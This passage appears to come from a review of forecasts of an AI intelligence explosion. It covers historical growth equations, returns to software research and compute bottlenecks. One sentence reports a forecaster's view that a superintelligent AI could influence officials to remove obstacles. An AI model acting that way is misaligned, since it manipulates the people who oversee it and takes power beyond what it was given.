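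The AI Futures Project also disputes that adoption is slow today. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These findings are compatible, because many people can have tried AI without using it for much of their work.

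The history of electricity is evidence about how quickly factories and households adopt an invention, but not about how quickly researchers improve one, and electricity couldn't do research itself. The slow spread of earlier technologies is therefore compatible with AI rapidly improving itself inside a laboratory. If that happened, the AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can refuse to give an AI that kind of power, however capable it is. Past technologies can't settle this disagreement because none of them could try to influence officials.

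A forecast from 2021 shows why it helps to separate the two claims. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027* and worked on the study of jumps, tried to describe the next five years of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction, a point he conceded.

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, and METR estimated that it accounted for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That now looks wrong if the term includes loops in which people still do part of the work, though it may still be right if the term covers only loops that run without them.

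Their claim about the economy has held up better. More than a billion people use AI, but world output is nowhere near doubling in four years. This doesn't count much against the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to change the laboratories before the wider economy, or of Christiano, who didn't say when his four-year doubling would begin.

### Whether analogies improve forecasts

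Alexander lists Christiano's and Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Christiano's included ships, computers and chess programs, and Yudkowsky's included nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The AI Impacts data support some of these better than others. Chess progressed smoothly, as Christiano said, and nuclear weapons were a huge jump, as Yudkowsky said. But one of the ten large, robust jumps was in ships, which counts against Christiano's view. And the record for flying speed jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress only once, in 1956, though the data begin in 1903 and can't show how big a change the first flight was.

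People who choose their own examples can easily pick ones that support the conclusion they favor. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure that makes this harder. Experts list past cases that resemble the one they are forecasting, rate how similar each case is, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator, not the expert, then works out the forecast from these answers.

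The researchers asked experts to predict the decisions that those involved in eight conflicts would make. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make the experts more accurate.

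The procedure improved the forecasts, but more than half were still wrong. The 60 percent figure is also harder to interpret than the other two, because experts who know several similar cases, and have lived through one, may forecast better whatever method they use.

These results support using analogies in general more than they support any forecast about AI. The researchers could score every answer because they knew how each conflict had ended, and the experts only had to choose from a list of possible decisions. Someone forecasting takeoff has to estimate a speed, which could take almost any value, and nobody can score the estimate yet. Conflicts are also common, so an expert might well have taken part in a similar one. No one has direct experience of a technology that took over its own research, so forecasters of an intelligence explosion can't meet the condition under which analogies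 worked best.

Christiano and Yudkowsky could still have borrowed the procedure by listing all the technologies they considered relevant, including the awkward ones, and rating their similarity to AI before anyone looked up how suddenly each had progressed. Their ratings would probably have differed, since they disagree about whether self-improvement makes AI unlike everything else on the list. But a third person could have worked out what each set of ratings implied.

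## Equations fitted to the whole of human growth

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* that gave Friday, 13 November 2026 as the date on which the human population would become infinite. They had collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and found an equation that fitted them. Their work combined the two methods of forecasting an explosion, because von Foerster wrote a differential equation and took its constants from two thousand years of historical data. Economists and forecasters have since fitted similar equations to world output, and some of them think the results are relevant to AI.

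The formula was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates differed from it by about 7 percent on average. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

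Since the exponent is nearly 1, the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that, by this formula, a population doubling about every 30 years in 1960 should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

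The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| January 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

When the date arrived, there were about 8.3 billion people. The margin of error is too small to explain the difference. Even with the blow-up moved to 2032, the formula gives about 33 billion people today.

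For more than thirty years, though, the formula predicted population well, with the real population slightly ahead of it. In 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose its accuracy only around 1993.

In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the article with von Foerster, who had wanted to show that a model with unchanging rules was hopeless and that people should limit population growth before the planet's limits did. He didn't expect an infinite population. Cohen objects that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation left this out, but the article discussed how to bring the average family down to just above two children.

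### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster suggested that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave a more precise mechanism, in which more people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people. Kremer assumed that any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so one person's invention can help everyone. He also assumed, as the economist Thomas Malthus had, that population grows until there is only just enough food for everyone.

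These assumptions lead to von Foerster's curve in a few steps. Let output be A·P^(2/3), where A is the level of technology and P is the population. The exponent is below 1 because extra workers share the same land. Output per person is then A/P^(1/3). If population growth always pushes output per person back down to subsistence, A/P^(1/3) stays constant, so P rises by about 3 percent whenever A rises by 1 percent.

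Now suppose that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that each idea improves technology by a small percentage. The growth rate of A is then proportional to P. Since P grows three times as fast as A, its growth rate is proportional to P too:

(1/P)·dP/dt = c·P, or dP/dt = c·P²

This is the power law with q = 2. Its solution is P = 1/(c(T − t)), where T is the date of the blow-up. This curve is a hyperbola with an exponent of 1, almost exactly the 0.99 that von Foerster fitted. If each idea adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, q is 5/3, which is still high enough for a blow-up.

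Kremer found that the growth rate of world population was roughly proportional to its size for most of history. He also compared societies that had no contact with each other and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This comparison is stronger evidence than the world trend alone, since many things besides population changed over the same period. But societies with more people often had more land and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain their faster progress.

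### How the loop broke while the curve still fitted

Kremer's loop depends on extra output producing extra people. That stopped happening as countries grew richer, because parents with higher incomes chose to have fewer children. Nater (2026) writes in *Experts* that two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries where women have fewer than 2.1 children on average, roughly the number that keeps a population stable.

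World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, as David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Von Foerster's formula predicted that growth would keep rising, from 1.7 percent in 1968 to 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020.

The slowdown took years to show in the population total because population had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s, which put it ahead. In 1990, after two decades of slowing growth, the formula was only about 6 percent too low, within its usual error. Someone who checked only the total would have noticed the problem about 25 years after growth peaked.

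Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the forecast became more precise as the date approached. With the same formula, they wrote, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But those margins are valid only if the equation has the right form. An error in an equation's form is called structural error, and better values for the constants can't remove it. More population estimates would have determined von Foerster's constants more exactly without adding a term for parents' choices.

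### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman, who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted a model that included accidents such as plagues, wars and the fall of Rome. A plague that kills a third of the population lowers output for generations, so a curve that is too high in one century will probably be too high in the next. Ordinary curve-fitting treats the errors in different centuries as independent. Roodman also hoped that randomness would make the blow-up possible instead of inevitable.

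He used world output instead of population, because he thought it a better guide to how much a society can innovate. His main series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people each living on the equivalent of $400 a year. That makes $1.6 billion in total, and by 2019 the figure was $73.6 trillion. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), gives the equation informally as

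growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

Here y is output, and s and δ are constants. δ covers steady gains or losses that don't depend on the size of the economy, such as machines wearing out. B determines how much the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling the economy raises the main term of its growth rate by about 46 percent. Without δ and the shocks, the equation is the power law with q = 1.55.

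Roodman then ran 10,000 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC and another 10,000 starting in 2019. In the first set, the median date of the blow-up was 1527, but chance made the date vary widely. Of twenty histories he plotted separately, one blew up by 3000 BC and others still hadn't by AD 5000. In the second set, the median date was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never blow up was about 1 in 10^69.

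That last number is not a credible estimate for the real world, because it accounts for random shocks and uncertainty about the constants but not for structural error, which ruined von Foerster's forecast.

Roodman tested the form of his equation. For a series of dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated the years up to that date, and checked where the real figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the simulated range. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Growth sped up more sharply in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and recently it has been slower and steadier than predicted.

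The problem has persisted since 2019. The smooth version of Roodman's curve, which reaches infinity in 2047, implies that the world economy would by now be growing by more than 8 percent a year, but it is growing by about 3 percent.

Roodman still didn't think the infinity was just a quirk of curve-fitting. In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth settles at a steady rate only because Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed pace whatever happens in the economy. Without that assumption, growth tends to accelerate.

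Roodman shows this with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every input increases by the amount of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. As each input grows from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42, output grows from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764.

These numbers are huge but finite, because the model's economy grows in separate steps. Roodman suggests that something similar would happen in reality, since inventions take time to spread. He also tried a version in which production uses up natural resources, and a collapse followed the explosion. He interprets the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might someday "spike or plunge". He considers AI the most plausible cause of a spike. The claim that the economy is unstable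 is much weaker than a forecast of a date, and the failure of the model's recent predictions undermines it less.

### What the ancient figures can show

The idea that growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years depends on population estimates for periods with almost no censuses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to, apparently, a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that the record gives very little support to steady acceleration. A single change around the Industrial Revolution would explain the record at least as well.

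Even taken at face value, the population figures don't show growth speeding up steadily. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) lists Kremer's series, in which population doubled about every 1,200 years from 5000 BC to 1000 BC and about every 570 years from 1000 BC to AD 1. Growth then slowed, with a doubling time of about 1,560 years between AD 1 and AD 1000.

Garfinkel tested for acceleration by fitting the growth rate to a·P^b, where P is population. Growth is exponential if b is zero, and accelerates towards infinity in a finite time if b is above zero. In Kremer's simple model, b is 1. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, Garfinkel found that b was not clearly above zero until he included the years up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the range for b was roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving longer periods more weight made b clearly positive, but that result depended mostly on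 the single growth figure for 10,000 BC to 5000 BC.

Including the Industrial Revolution makes b positive, but we can infer little about earlier history from this. Garfinkel points out that b would also be positive for a population that didn't grow before 1700 and grew by 2 percent a year afterwards.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had concentrated too much on whether b is 1, when any value above zero leads to a blow-up. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero was the more important question. His range for b includes both zero and positive values, so the data up to 1700 can't answer it.

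Christiano, who had argued for gradual AI progress from the history of technology, defended the accelerating curve with a rough calculation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. In Kremer's figures it rose only about 40-fold over those 10,000 years, so growth must have sped up at some point. But Christiano accepted that the population estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise over the earlier period, and most of the evidence for acceleration disappears.

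He argued that forecasters who discard the bad data should fall back on whatever they found plausible beforehand. For him that was continuous acceleration, which needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate growth modes. Continuous acceleration also fits the better-documented centuries, which no single exponential can, because the population's doubling time kept falling. It was about 330 years between 1500 and 1750, 136 years in the following century, and 94 years in the century after that.

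Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same, and he thought economic history favoured a transition. The Industrial Revolution started in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, made very little technological progress in the same period. This is odd if more people mean more ideas. Christiano replied that Roodman's model allows for random delays of around 500 years at that stage of history, so China might have industrialised somewhat later. That defence is reasonable, but it means few events in any one country could count against the model.

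Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole period, but "reasonable" overstates the strength of the evidence from before 1500.

### One record and several futures

The same history therefore supports both a smooth hyperbola and a series of exponentials like Hanson's, in which growth is steady until a faster mode takes over. The two give very different forecasts for the next few decades. On Roodman's hyperbola, world output reaches about $500 trillion in 2037. If the economy instead stays in its present mode and grows by 3 percent a year from 2019, output in 2037 will be about $125 trillion.

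Roodman pointed out that the series of exponentials also ends up predicting a singularity, because by Hanson's reasoning the next growth mode could be followed within days by another that is much faster still. Garfinkel accepted that someone who knows only that growth has jumped twice might well put the chance of another jump above 50 percent. In practice, the two views differ in how much warning to expect. Growth should already be speeding up if it follows a hyperbola, but with separate modes it could stay near 3 percent until shortly before a jump.

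The growth rate might also have peaked. A commenter on Christiano's post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy was growing by about 6 percent a year around 1965 and has doubled three times since, yet now grows by only about 3.5 percent. The commenter thinks this has never happened before. Earlier slowdowns ended, as Roodman says, but they didn't coincide with a worldwide fall in births.

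### Whether AI could take the place of extra people

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains both the long acceleration and the recent steady growth with one theory. For most of the last ten thousand years, extra output led to more labour, more capital and better technology, which raised output further. When richer people stopped having larger families, extra output no longer led to more labour. Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that ideas get harder to find, so even steady growth requires an ever larger population. This would make it unsurprising that growth stopped accelerating. Growth could accelerate again if extra output once more produced extra workers.

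AI might make this possible, because a company can spend its income on chips and run more copies of a system that does research. A comment on Alexander's post *1960 The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* makes this point and argues that population growth would no longer be the main constraint. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reviews some economic models that replace population with AI labour in this way.

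But restoring the loop wouldn't by itself bring an explosion soon. Suppose that output grows by 3 percent a year with today's researchers, that its growth rate is proportional to total research labour, and that AI currently adds 1 percent to the human researchers' labour. If AI labour increases only in step with output, it will take about 130 years to match the human researchers, and the blow-up will come after 154 years. If AI labour also halves in price every year, it will match them in a little over six years, and the blow-up will come in less than eleven. We can't use historical growth rates to choose between these cases, because they contain no information about the price of AI labour. Both cases also leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

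For AI to act as added population, it would have to do research that would otherwise need a person, including deciding what to investigate and judging the results. If people still have to do some essential part, the number of people will continue to limit progress. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic, but this estimate covers only one company in one industry.

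More copies would also have to produce more ideas. In Kremer's account, a larger population produces more ideas because different people try different things. A million copies of one AI system might keep producing the same idea, or spend most of their time waiting for the same experiments. Researchers could study this by giving a set of unsolved problems to teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand copies, and measuring how much more the larger teams discover.

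Finally, the results would have to pay for more AI labour. Investors can fund a rapid increase for some years in the hope of later profits, and this would look much like a working loop. Evidence of an actual loop would be that income from AI's own work covers the cost of expanding it, and that the expansion continues when outside money becomes scarce.

All this would show up late in world output. In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Christiano imagined an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about 10. Since growth is 3 percent, there is probably no automated sector of that size and speed yet, but a much smaller one could be growing just as fast without visibly changing the total.

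## Equations built from the economics of research

Kremer's loop could start again if AI systems did research in place of people. But his model assumes that new ideas stay as easy to find as the first ones, and in many fields they get harder to find. Economists' standard rule for how fast a field progresses allows for this. Forecasters can put AI labour into the rule to derive a progress function, instead of guessing one or fitting it to the growth of the whole economy.

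### From researchers to a progress function

The economist Charles Jones published the rule in 1995 to explain how productivity grows:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a given team can achieve by about 29 percent.

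Now suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips, C, stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Jones's law then becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law P(y) = k·y^q, where k = δ·C^λ and q = 1 + λ − β. A larger stock of chips raises k but doesn't change q. Growth accelerates towards a blow-up if q is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β.

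Economists usually express this condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. This is roughly how many times A doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the threshold is r = 1. Ord calls differential equations a logical choice for modelling self-improvement because they are the standard way to model feedback in physics, engineering and economics. Another advantage of this equation is that people can try to measure its exponents, which describe research.

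A toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows where the threshold comes from. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that needs eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs three papers and the third needs four and a half, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

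The threshold can matter less than it seems. The table sets λ to 0.6 and compares two values of β, one on each side of the threshold. Times are multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 | 13.9 |
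| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| Time to reach infinity | 14.9 | never |

If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes a thousand times more efficient after 3.7 years in one case and 7 years in the other. People living through either would probably call it explosive. The two curves behave in opposite ways in the limit, but no real system will reach it. Forethought makes a similar point about an r of 0.7, which is well below the threshold. At that r, if the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

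How sharply progress accelerates depends on q, which equals 1 + λ(1 − 1/r), so r alone doesn't determine that either. If r is 1.4, q is 1.29 when λ is 1 but only 1.14 when λ is 0.5. From the same starting growth rate, the blow-up takes twice as long to arrive with the lower λ. A forecaster who wants a date therefore needs separate estimates of λ and β.

### Measuring the returns to research

If research labour and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. In the United States, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15 percent a year, which gives an r of about 0.27. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used a method that allows for random fluctuations and got about 0.25. If AI researchers faced returns like these, their progress would slow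 quickly.

Software seems to offer higher returns. Forethought collected estimates of r for five kinds of software. All the estimates came from Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and his co-authors worked.

| Field | Central estimate of r | What became more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Computing used to train a system |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Amount of experience needed in training |
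| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Finding a solution |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | Finding a solution |
| Chess | 0.8 | Computing needed to play at a given strength |

The chess figure rests on much better data than the others. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is open source, and its developers test every proposed change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* could therefore track Stockfish's progress from 2013 to 2024 and use the number of tests as a measure of research effort. The paper converts each gain in Elo points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, a scale that suits Jones's law. The result was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly below the threshold, but the true value could easily be above it.

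For each of the other four fields, the researchers had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years. They measured effort by counting the authors who had published on the subject. They started with a deliberately vague prior guess about the exponents and updated it on that figure. All four central estimates came out above 1, but none was clearly above 1 statistically. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess.

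Forethought first raised these numbers, because developers also improve AI after its main training, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and these gains multiply the gains from better training. Forethought thought this might double r, and that new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. This gave a best guess for r of about 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power for their experiments, and AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips would not have one.

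Each of these adjustments is a matter of judgement and is larger than the gap between the chess estimate and the threshold. The final range runs from a clear fizzle to a strong explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But these estimates are also very uncertain.

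### What the estimates leave out

Deciding whose research to count is difficult. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people who work on the best ones, or everyone in the world who writes programs that play games. In a new field the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts with almost nobody, and faster growth in effort means a lower estimate of r for the same progress. Ideas from neighbouring fields also contribute but aren't counted.

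Even with 66 years of American data, Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the measured research input had no effect on productivity. They concluded that the usual measure of research, which divides spending on intellectual property by the wages of educated workers, may not capture the effort that matters.

Even perfect measurements might not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. Suppose research labour grows by 4 percent a year and efficiency by 2 percent. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 fits this exactly, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1. In the American data, labour and productivity moved together so closely that the long record provided only about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but the formula for q shows that r alone isn't enough to calculate when a blow-up would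 occur.

The quantity A causes a different problem, because it measures efficiency rather than intelligence. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold by 2026. This makes an old system much faster to train, but even a billion copies of GPT-2 couldn't do AI research. The derivation avoids this problem by starting with AI that can already do everything a human researcher does, and then counting copies.

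Even then, the relevant efficiency is how much compute it takes to run a copy. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs. Forethought counts an increase in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling the number of copies would. The definition is sensible, but nobody has measured how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

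Every estimate of r also comes from research that people did, so using these estimates in the equation assumes that AI researchers will face the same diminishing returns. The equation therefore still relies on a historical analogy, though a narrower and probably better one than Hanson's comparison with farming and industry, since past software research resembles future software research more closely than they do. But r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

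### Whether chips would hold the researchers back

AI researchers need chips both to run on and to do experiments, but the derivation above left out the chips needed for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher can run only a thousandth as many experiments of a given size.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm with ten cars gains nothing from a hundredth driver, so its elasticity is close to zero. A farmer can bring in the same harvest with one large machine or many people using hand tools, so the elasticity is high.

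Suppose that thinking and computing count equally in research, and that thinking increases a millionfold while computing stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, total research effort increases about 250,000-fold. If it is 1, effort increases 1,000-fold. If it is 0.5, effort never quite doubles, however much thinking increases.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, λ must still exceed β. At exactly 1, only the part of λ that comes from thinking counts, so if computing accounts for two-thirds of research effort, r must exceed 3. Below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers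 could then have caused an explosion without AI.

The researchers tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace employees with computing will buy more computing per employee. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1 percent rise in relative wages leads to 2 percent more computing per employee. The researchers collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

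One analysis of the data used the total computing power available for research and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. Another used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is within its margin of error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments indispensable.

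The results differ because computing became much cheaper while AI models became much larger. As the price of a unit of computing fell relative to researchers' wages, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the cost of an experiment on the scale of the newest models rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that they could not use more researchers' time instead.

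Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The researchers had no direct figures on computing for research, so they assumed that it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, so the data offer little evidence of how companies would respond if it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

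The underlying question is whether useful experiments must be run at nearly the scale of the newest models. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also design better experiments, stop failed ones sooner, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing.

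But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, shrinking experiments by a fixed factor isn't enough. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many, but that number won't grow as the AI researchers multiply. More efficient software doesn't help either, because it improves the newest models as much as it improves the experiments. Researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from smaller and smaller experiments, and nobody knows how long they could do that. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, reviewed this evidence in September 2026 and judged it mixed.

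### Loops that run through other industries

Chips can improve too, because AI can help design and pay for better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy as a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

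A simple case with only software and chips illustrates how loops combine. Suppose that both fields follow Jones's law, and that better software and better chips each increase the supply of AI labour. Let f be the percentage by which research effort in a field rises when AI labour rises by 1 percent. It is 1 if AI does all the work and close to 0 if people still do nearly everything. An explosion then requires

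f(software)·r(software) + f(chips)·r(chips) > 1

If r for software is 0.9, fully automating software research is not enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that r for the kind of chips AI uses was about 5 between 2006 and 2022, though it warns that this may be too high. If AI's contribution to chip research is only 0.05, chips add 0.25 to the total, bringing it to 1.15, which is enough for an explosion.

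This helps to explain the paper's most striking result. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output reached a singularity within six years. That figure depends on the assumed amounts of automation, so it isn't a prediction of when this will happen. New chip factories also take years to build, which the simple case above ignores.

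Some research tasks may be very hard to automate, and one such task can hold up all the others. The researchers found that an explosion could still happen if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Chan and colleagues note that there are no good data on which tasks will remain or how much they would slow research. The network model makes an explosion possible under a wider range of conditions than the software loop alone, but it also includes more numbers that nobody has measured.

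### How strong the loop is now

AI already does part of the research, so it might be possible to measure how strongly better software now speeds up further progress in software. Cunningham and colleagues' general method is to find, for each path by which this happens, the percentage change at the end that follows from a 1 percent change at the start, and then add up the results. If the total is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

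In Jones's law, better software affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, which contributes 1 − β, and it adds AI labour, which contributes λ if AI does all the research. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, the total is 1.1. If research effort rises by only 0.3 percent when AI labour rises by 1 percent, the second contribution falls to 0.18 and the total to 0.68. AI would then speed up research noticeably, but progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

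Cunningham and colleagues applied this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain per point had been about 9 percent since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity and 15 percent to a fourfold gain.

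By this estimate, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the researchers found ample evidence that it has been getting stronger. They call the calculation rough, and it relies most on how much AI helps engineers, which is hard to measure. If discoveries depend mainly on experiments, engineers may write code much faster without making discoveries much faster.

Cunningham and colleagues add that the loop might strengthen only narrowly, with AI becoming extremely good at the kind of optimisation that makes AI training cheaper but improving much more slowly at other kinds of work. Software efficiency might then explode with little effect on the wider economy.

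### The case for experiments

More years of the same kind of data would not settle these disagreements. AI companies have hired more people, bought more chips and trained larger models all at the same time, so we can't tell from the records which of these produced the progress. A model in which researchers can make up for a lack of chips fits the past about as well as one in which they can't. The two models make different predictions only when research effort grows far faster than computing power, which has never happened in a human laboratory.

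AI agents make it possible to create this situation on purpose. If thinking and computing again count equally, doubling a team's researchers while keeping the same number of chips multiplies its research effort by 1.33 with an elasticity of 0.5, and by 1.46 with an elasticity of 2. A study of human teams would struggle to detect the difference. With a hundred times as many researchers, the factors are about 2 and 30. A company could run a test of that size with AI agents, though it could not hire that many people.

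Whitfill and Wu say they plan to measure the elasticity with randomised trials. Such a trial could randomly give some teams more chips and others more researchers. The results would then not depend on companies' reasons for buying chips, which confound the existing data.

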